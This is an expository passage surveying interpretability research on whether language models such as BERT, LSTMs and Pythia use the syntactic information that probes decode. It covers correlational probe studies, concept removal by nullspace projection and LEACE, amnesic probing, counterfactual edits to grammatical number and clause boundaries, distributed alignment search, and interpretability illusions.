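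Current models that take images as well as text also carry a lot of information that isn't needed to answer a question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three of these models whether a picture contained a particular object. Probes on the hidden states could predict the colours and number of the other objects almost perfectly. But the models' scores for "yes" and "no" mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was.

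### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on the syntax that probes find, models with higher probe scores might be expected to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained three probes on each: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP's minimal pairs and fitted the line

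BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a UUAS ten points higher went with a BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and the adjusted R² was 0.049, so UUAS explained about 5% of the variance in accuracy between models. The orthogonal probe predicted accuracy no better, and the slope for the head-word probe was zero.

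Agarwal and colleagues also fitted the line separately for each grammatical phenomenon. The only significant result was for anaphor agreement, the rule that makes *herself* and not *himself* refer back to a woman. The adjusted R² was 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal probe. For subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend more directly on the tree, the slope was slightly negative.

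A correlation could also arise because some models have better hidden states for every purpose. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task without syntax, predicting the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This probe's score significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Since an unrelated probe can predict accuracy on one grammatical test by chance, they advise caution about the result for anaphor agreement too.

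UUAS counts every link in the sentence, but a minimal pair may depend on only one. The researchers therefore took four difficult sets of pairs and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link, such as the one from subject to verb. In three of the four sets, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of sentences. If each were right half the time, independently of the other, they would agree on 50%.

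These results are a good reason not to rank models' grammatical ability by their probe scores, but they are weaker evidence about whether any single model uses the syntax it encodes. Even if all 32 models relied on the link between subject and verb and encoded it well enough for BLiMP's sentences, their UUAS could differ because of links that BLiMP doesn't test, or because some models store the tree in a form that a linear map fits poorly. The correlation would then be close to zero although every model used the tree.

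The sample is also small. With 32 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to be significant, and the overall fit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Agarwal and colleagues also compared, within each model, the UUAS of sentences where the model chose correctly with the UUAS of those where it didn't. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher UUAS for the correct choices in at least five models. This comparison is also correlational, as they did not alter any hidden states.

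### Removing a property by projection

A more direct test is to remove a property from a model's hidden states and see whether the model does worse. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method, iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe's weights are w, its prediction depends only on the dot product w·x, so making this zero for every vector leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

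x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

This is the projection x′ = Px with P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖². Suppose each hidden state has two components, and a probe for grammatical number has learned w = (1, 1).

| Word | x | w·x | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
| key | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| dogs | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| dog | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

After the projection, "keys" and "key" have the same vector, as do "dogs" and "dog", but the two nouns remain distinct.

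In a real hidden state, one projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find another direction that partly predicts the property. The method therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until the probes do no better than guessing the most common label. The complete operation is the product of all the projections. With 41 labels, each round can remove 41 directions, so several rounds can remove most of the dimensions of a vector of 768 numbers. In the two-number example, a second round would reduce every vector to zero.

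*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaces the trained probe with class averages. Its method, mean projection, removes the direction from the average vector of one class to the average of the others. In the example, the plural nouns average (2, 2) and the singular ones (−2, −2), so the direction is again (1, 1). On word vectors, one mean projection removed gender about as well as repeated nullspace projection, which the original experiments ran for 35 rounds, and it disturbed the similarities between other words less.

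Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Equal means suffice because, for convex losses such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every vector were replaced by the mean of its class. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the classifier cannot distinguish the classes.

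Many maps make the means equal. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

LEACE subtracts the overall mean μ from the representation x and applies W, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part that varies with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Finally, LEACE subtracts the result from the original x. For k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

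An ordinary projection moves each vector at right angles to the space that remains. LEACE can move them at a slant, which preserves more of the original variation when the removed direction is correlated with others. The data in the four-noun example are symmetrical, so both methods give the same result.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer, passed the edited vectors to the part of the network that predicts words, and measured accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

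In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was 94%. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
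| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations lowered its word-prediction accuracy by about 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Probes also decoded phrase boundaries easily, with accuracy well above the 59% from always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT might still use phrase boundaries in layers before the one where the researchers removed them.

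The dependency result is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 random dimensions out of 768 was almost as harmful as removing the 738 that the method selected.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the loss in word prediction, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the losses also depend on how many directions the method removed. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a decodable property can be unnecessary for a given step.

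Elazar and colleagues then hid the words from BERT, so that it had to predict them from context. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy unevenly: from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. Instead of "and", "of" and "a", BERT predicted words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". This pattern is more informative than an average drop in accuracy, because confusing function words with content words is an error one would expect without part-of-speech information.

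Newer removal methods give a very different estimate for dependency relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with visible words. Each pair of figures below gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

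| Method | Dependency relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency relations, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses the relations. With the newer methods, removing dependency relations caused a smaller loss of 7 to 15 points, but removing random directions caused less than half a point of loss. This difference is much stronger evidence that BERT uses information tied to dependency relations, at least when reproducing a visible word.

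### The layers where removal hurts

Probing had suggested that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time, then running the remaining layers as usual. When BERT could see the words, performance fell most after removal at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points more than when random directions were removed, although the tags were easy to decode from every layer. When the words were hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. So the layer where a property is easiest to decode is not necessarily the one where removing it does the most harm.

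Belrose and colleagues also found the greatest effect at layer 11 when they used LEACE on visible words. In their own run with nullspace projection, the effect peaked at layer 6. That method removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so the layer 6 peak may have little to do with part of speech.

BERT's later layers can evidently rebuild much of the part-of-speech information removed from an earlier layer. After Elazar and colleagues removed the tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could predict them nearly as well as before, with a loss of 6 to 13 points. After removal from a higher layer, the loss was 17 to 46 points. Removal at layer 11 leaves only one layer to rebuild the information, so even that result does not show that BERT ignores part of speech before layer 11.

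### Traces, correlates and copies

If removing a property lowers accuracy, we can infer that the model used it, but only by assuming that the removal left everything else the model needs intact. If accuracy stays the same, we can infer that the model did not use the property, but only by assuming that no trace or copy of it survived. Researchers have challenged both assumptions.

Linear removal can leave information that non-linear methods can recover. Suppose plural nouns are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular nouns are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every plural and −1 for every singular, and a network with non-linear layers could compute that product.

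*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two classes with equal means can still differ, even on a linear score. For example, a score could be 1 for nine in ten plural nouns and −9 for the rest, with the signs reversed for singular nouns. Both classes would average zero, but a random plural noun would outscore a random singular noun 81% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues reply that networks seem to encode many features linearly, so linear removal may often be enough. They doubt that a general non-linear method is feasible, since a hidden state could in principle contain a property in encrypted form. Some methods do remove part of the non-linear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes one that repeatedly trains a small neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to remove what it detects. In any case, leftover traces would make a property look less important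 than it is, so they can't explain why removing part of speech does so much harm.

Removal also takes away correlated features, which is the more serious problem for positive results. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even under ideal conditions, where a property has its own coordinates and these predict it perfectly. A probe trained to maximize the margin between classes will still give weight to a correlated feature if that widens the margin.

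Their example is a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender and the second profession, and the classifier looks only at the sign of the second. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, a probe for gender might learn the direction (1, 1). Projecting out that direction turns (1, 0.5) into (0.25, −0.25). This flips the sign of the second coordinate, so the classifier's answer changes even though it never used gender.

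Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem in trained networks. They built classifiers that did not use a given property, then removed that property by nullspace projection. In one test, the classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance whenever contradiction and negation words were correlated in the data used for removal. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier relied on negation words.

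The same problem affects syntax, since dependency relations are closely tied to parts of speech. Removing the label "determiner of" also removes much of the information that a word is a determiner. To check for unrelated damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the edited network and retrained its final part. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for every property except dependency relations, where it reached only 74%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, using mean projection and LEACE, restored accuracy to about 97% for all three properties they tested. But returning the dependency labels also returns most of the part-of-speech information, so the check doesn't show which of the two the model was missing.

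A more precise removal method such as LEACE doesn't solve this, because it has to remove every linear correlation with the label, whatever feature causes it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, an alternative that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the task's own labels. That could protect the information about profession in Kumar and colleagues' example. It would help less in word prediction, where the task's label is the word itself. Most words have one usual part of speech, so protecting everything linearly related to the word would also protect its part of speech.

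If a hidden state stores the same information more than once, an experiment can fail to show that the model uses it. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a hidden state with two identical copies of a parse tree. A probe might learn to read only the second copy while the model uses only the first. An experimenter who edited the copy the probe reads would then see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the tree.

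They found signs of such redundancy in BERT. The first half of each hidden state in layer 4 carried an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the second half carried 2.6. The whole vector carried only 2.7, so most of the information must be in both halves.

To fix this, they hid a random part of the hidden state at each training step, which forces the probe to draw on every copy of the information. They tested the probes on ambiguous sentences such as *The man saw the girl and the dog was/were tall*. The verb should be "was" if the man saw only the girl, and "were" if the girl and the dog are both tall. The researchers changed BERT's hidden states until the probe read one parse or the other. With ordinary probes for tree depth, this hardly affected the verb. With the new probes, the parse with a plural subject clearly raised the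 probability of a plural verb. They also found evidence that a BERT model trained to answer questions uses the information, where earlier work had found none.

LEACE removes the property from every coordinate of a vector at once, so it handles copies within that vector but not copies in vectors the experimenter doesn't edit. When Elazar and colleagues edited earlier layers, for instance, they did not change BERT's special tokens. Later layers may also recompute the property from the surrounding words.

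Belrose and colleagues therefore removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. They started with the lowest layer and fitted each removal with the earlier ones already in place. The table shows the resulting prediction error for GPT-style models, in bits per byte of text. The last column shows the error of a baseline that uses only the frequency of each token.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Token frequencies only |
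|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random removal had almost no effect, while removing part of speech more than doubled the error in every model. But Pythia 12B did worse than the baseline, which ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model that bad, so some of the added error probably comes from disrupting the network in other ways.

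A rise in error also doesn't show how the model used the property. Removing number from "keys" should only make the model about as likely to predict "is" as "are". Testing whether the model switches to "is" requires replacing plural with singular.

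## Changing a grammatical feature and watching the output

Replacing plural with singular tests a more specific prediction than removing number does. If the model uses number to choose its verbs, making "keys" singular should raise the probability of "is" and lower that of "are". Making "key" plural should do the opposite. Neither edit should matter when the verb agrees with another noun. General damage to the representation is unlikely to produce this whole pattern.

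### Moving a hidden state across a probe's boundary

A linear probe with weights w and no constant term splits the space in two. It labels a hidden state x plural if w·x is positive and singular if it is negative. The part of x that the probe reads is

p = (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

Concept removal subtracts p once, which leaves the state on the boundary. Subtracting it twice gives the mirror image on the other side:

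x′ = x − 2p

The table flips the four nouns from the previous section, again with w = (1, 1).

| Word | x | p | Number flipped, x − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (−1, −3) |
| key | (−1, −3) | (−2, −2) | (3, 1) |
| dogs | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−3, −1) |
| dog | (−3, −1) | (−2, −2) | (1, 3) |

Removal made "keys" and "key" identical, while flipping turns each into the other. Real hidden states are less tidy, and a property usually takes up several directions. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, therefore find a set of perpendicular directions by iterative nullspace projection and push the state to the chosen side of every boundary:

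x⁺ = x_N + α Σ_w |w·x| w

x⁻ = x_N − α Σ_w |w·x| w

Each w has length 1, x_N is what remains of the state after removing all the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. With one direction and α = 1, the edit leaves the state unchanged if it was already on the chosen side and otherwise replaces it with its mirror image.

### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe to correct agreement errors in an LSTM language model. They trained probes to predict from its internal states whether the main verb would be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The researchers therefore made their correction there:

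1. The LSTM reads the sentence up to the subject and stops.
2. Probes predict the verb's number from the hidden states and memory cells of both layers.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the correct number and move the states a small step in the direction that reduces the probes' error.
4. The LSTM reads the rest of the sentence, starting from the altered states.

The edit raised agreement accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same structure. It had little other effect. Before the edit, the LSTM slightly preferred "suggest" in *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests/suggest*. The edit lowered that word's log score from −5.70 to −6.44, while the score for "suggests" barely changed, from −5.75 to −5.69.

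The higher accuracy means that the rest of the network responds to the information the probes read, not that the LSTM's own grammar improved, since the researchers supplied the correct grammatical number. The correction eliminated only about a third of the errors on natural sentences. Every edit pushed towards the right answer, so pushing correct sentences towards the wrong verb would have been a useful second test.

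### Inside or outside a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues changed whether BERT encodes a position as inside a relative clause, instead of changing number itself. In *The skater that the officers love is happy*, the verb "is" stands outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, encoding the verb's position as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, because "officers" is the subject there.

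To find the relevant directions, they trained probes to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences used the same words in both classes, which made it harder for the probes to rely on word identity. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in *My cousin that liked the book hated movies* but outside one in *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the probes couldn't pick up agreement from forms like "is" and "are".

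The researchers then masked the verb in new sentences, edited its hidden state at one layer along eight directions, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They divided the probability of the wrong verb by the combined probability of "is" and "are". Before the edit, this share averaged 8% in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. The table gives the results for BERT-base.

| Edit to the masked verb | Sentences | Change in error probability |
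|---|---|---|
| Encoded as inside the clause | Nouns differ in number | Up by as much as 14 points, at layer 7 |
| Encoded as outside the clause | Nouns differ in number | Down by at most 2 points, at layer 6 |
| Encoded as outside the clause | Only those BERT originally got wrong | Down by as much as 16 points, at layer 6 |
| Either | Nouns match, or no relative clause | No significant change |
| Same edit along random directions | Nouns differ in number | Very small, with no consistent pattern |

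Changing information about clauses gives better evidence of syntax than correcting number directly. When the experimenters did this, the verb's number changed as English grammar predicts, and only where the clause boundary mattered. Edits learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to encode clause boundaries partly in a form that different types of relative clause share.

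The effect was modest, however. Even at layer 7, the average probability of an error stayed below a quarter, so either the edit missed some of the boundary information or BERT also relies on other cues. Probes could detect the boundary at every layer, but edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. BERT-large showed a similar pattern in layers 12 to 17 of 24.

### Editing the parse of an ambiguous sentence

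Some sentences allow two different parses, so an experimenter can replace one valid reading with another. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used sentences such as *When the dog scratched the vet [blank] ran*. If "the vet" is the subject of "ran", an adverb like "immediately" fits the blank. If "the vet" is the object of "scratched", the blank needs a subject for "ran", such as "she".

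Their method starts with a structural probe and a target parse. It adjusts the hidden states by gradient descent, leaving the probe and BERT unchanged, until the probe's prediction stops getting closer to the target. The later layers of BERT then process the adjusted states. With a three-layer distance probe, adjusting the states toward the parse that calls for an adverb made adverbs more probable than adjusting them toward the other parse did, across layers 5 to 19 of BERT-large. It also raised the probability of adverbs above the original level in layers 4 to 13. Depth probes had no consistent effect, and neither type of probe had a clear effect on a BERT model trained to answer questions.

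In 2022 Tucker and colleagues found effects in both cases where earlier experiments had found none. They used the probes described in the previous section, which are trained to use every copy of the information. These probes were less accurate at predicting trees, so a better parsing score doesn't necessarily make a probe more useful for guiding edits.

The 2022 study also used the edits to correct answers. In *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?*, the verb "was" shows that the cabinet is green. Moving the hidden states at layer 4 towards the correct parse improved the question-answering model's F1 score on 288 such prompts. But the edits never changed the predicted probabilities of two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by more than 1%. Both models always answered that the second sentence followed, so the results don't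 suggest that they used the parse. Given the history of the question-answering model, a better edit might still find an effect.

### Where BERT uses number

An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong word or layer. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences to find the words and layers where BERT uses number. They removed number instead of replacing it, so their results show where BERT depends on the information but not whether its output would change to match a false value.

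Removing grammatical number from the subject reduced agreement accuracy only up to layer 8, while removing it at the masked verb reduced accuracy only from about layer 9. Number must therefore pass from the subject to the verb's position in the earlier layers.

BERT also encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from the noun had almost no effect on agreement, and neither did removing the noun directions from the masked verb. Yet a single linear probe trained on both could predict number almost perfectly. When Lasri and colleagues removed this probe's directions, the edit affected agreement at the subject but had little effect at the masked verb. Someone relying on this probe could wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use number at the verb.

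To trace how number information gets from the subject to the verb, they blocked attention over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject, but by up to about 40 when no word could. Much of the information evidently travels through other words, so an edit to the subject can be partly undone if those words already carry the original value.

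### Learning a direction from its effect

A probe learns from labels, and the experimenter then hopes that its direction is one the model uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a direction that changes the output. It works with pairs of sentences, such as

- base: *The author near the senators*, which calls for "is"
- source: *The authors near the senators*, which calls for "are".

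Let x_b and x_s be the hidden states at the subject in the two sentences, and let a be a direction of length 1. The edit gives the base state the source's value along a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged:

x′ = x_b + ((x_s − x_b)·a) a

In the four-noun example, with a = (1, 1)/√2, giving "keys" the value of "dog" produces (−1, −3), the vector for "key". DAS starts from a random a, applies the edit, and adjusts a to make the source's verb more likely, minimising

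−Σ log p′(y_s | b, s)

where p′ is the edited model and y_s is the source's verb, here "are". The model's weights stay frozen, and training may use several pairs with the same two verbs.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with probes on 29 English tasks, including agreement, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method learned from 400 examples and had to change the output on 100 new ones. Every method supplied one direction for the same edit. The score is the logarithm of

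[p(y_b) / p(y_s)] × [p′(y_s) / p′(y_b)]

where p is the unedited model and y_b is the base's verb. Suppose the model gives "is" 80% and "are" 20%, and the edit reverses them. The result is 4 × 4 = 16, whose natural logarithm is about 2.8. An edit with no effect scores 0.

DAS can also learn to make a model produce arbitrary outputs unrelated to the grammatical property. The researchers therefore added a control task, similar to Hewitt and Liang's, and calculated an adjusted score called selectivity. The table gives averages over tasks. "Means" uses the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes as the direction.

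| Pythia model | DAS | Probe | Means | Random | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | Means, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS changed the output far more than any other method in all nine models. After the adjustment, linear probes did better than DAS in the six largest models. Much of DAS's lead therefore comes from its ability to steer a model towards whatever output DAS is trained to produce. Probe directions did far better than random ones, which is good evidence that they often overlap with directions the model uses.

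Ravfogel and colleagues' probes learned only where relative clauses begin and end, so a change in the verb's number after an edit was a real test of the hypothesis. DAS trains on the change in the output, so success on similar sentences is weaker evidence. Success on a different construction would be more informative.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses this kind of edit to compare constructions that linguists largely agree are related. In *What did the chef cook?*, the word "what" is called a filler because it comes early but serves as the object of "cook", which leaves a gap after the verb. Relative clauses, as in *the soup that the chef cooked*, have a gap too. Language models represented these constructions in similar ways, though the degree of similarity depended on how frequent a construction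 was, the type of filler and the surrounding context. Models therefore seem to share some structure across the constructions, but not as one rule that applies equally to all of them.

### Plural as a feature and singular as the default

Editing sparse features can show how a model divides grammatical number into parts. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M. They compared paired sentences with singular and plural subjects, looked for features whose values differed, and swapped each feature's value between the two sentences.

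They measured the result over 367 pairs of verb forms, so that a feature specific to "is" and "are" would not dominate. If B is the model's overall preference for singular verbs, the effect of giving a plural sentence the singular value is

(B_edited − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model's preference is the same for the edited sentence as for its singular counterpart. The reverse edit is scored the same way, against the plural counterpart. The table shows one prominent plural feature from each model's starting vectors. In each cell, the first number is the effect of removing the feature from a plural noun, and the second is the effect of adding it to a singular one.

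| Model | *The men in the park …* | *The men that the dog sees …* | *The man that the dogs …* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural feature had a much larger effect than adding it. Singular features were rare and weaker. The researchers found none on nouns in Pythia except in a set of especially long sentences, and they found only one in the starting vectors of the two larger models, in Llama. They concluded that the models use a one-sided code, in which a noun is singular unless something marks it as plural. Pythia's handling of verbs is consistent with this. A feature that favours singular verbs is active by default, and a plural subject mainly suppresses it.

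The unequal effects of adding and removing plural features are weaker support for the one-sided code than the shortage of singular features. Pythia marks plural nouns with several features, some stronger on words for people and others on words for objects. If producing a plural verb takes several of these features together, removing one could have a large effect while adding one had little, even if singular nouns had a feature of their own. Llama is also an exception, since adding its main plural feature worked better than removing it.

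The features also help explain attraction errors. In *The boys that the mother …*, the next verb should agree with "mother", but Pythia copies a plural feature from "boys" onto the words of the relative clause. Removing that feature from the last word strengthened the preference for a singular verb.

Pythia also marks plural nouns with features that have no effect on the verb when changed. A probe could predict number accurately from them, even though the model doesn't use them for agreement. Setting another feature on the last word of *The man that the dog sees* strongly promoted plural verbs, but its usual value there varied with the number of "dog", not "man". Changing it therefore didn't show how the model normally makes the verb agree with the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov recommend checking that a feature takes clearly different values in ordinary singular and plural sentences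 before concluding that the model uses it.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edited hidden state may be unlike anything the model produces on real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which in the four-noun example would move "keys" to (−7, −9), four times as far beyond the boundary as "key" or "dog". They found similar trends with other values of α, and random edits had little effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain their results. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues did see a decline when they pushed hidden states furthest with the probes that had the most input hidden during training. They suspected that those states had become unnatural.

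Taking a value from another sentence, as DAS does, avoids extreme values along the chosen direction, but combining that value with the rest of the hidden state can still produce an unnatural state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed why this matters in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In a simple version of their argument, a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real text, but later layers would make "are" more likely if it were positive and "is" more likely if it were negative.

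| Edit to a plural state (1, 0), using a singular source (−1, 0) | Result | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | (−1, 0) | None |
| Replace the value along (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | None |
| Replace the value along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Towards "is" |

The diagonal direction reads number from the unused coordinate and writes it into the dormant one. The output then changes exactly as the hypothesis predicts, although this hidden state plays no part in the model's normal choice of verb. DAS can find such a direction because it searches for whatever changes the output. Replacing the whole state reveals the problem here, because that leaves the output unchanged, and replacing only part of the state should not have a larger effect.

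In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion, arguing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions Makelov's group found in practice were artefacts of how it trained and evaluated the edits. The two-coordinate example still shows that a dormant pathway is possible, but not how often one misleads researchers in trained models. Checking the values a feature takes on real text helps to answer that question.

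A more general objection concerns the maps that connect hidden states to a hypothesis. DAS normally uses only linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In their experiments on identifying who receives something in a sentence, complex maps achieved perfect scores even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

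The dispute over probe complexity therefore also applies to interventions. Restricting the map to a few linear directions makes a successful edit more informative, but a linear edit can fail even when the model uses the property in another form.
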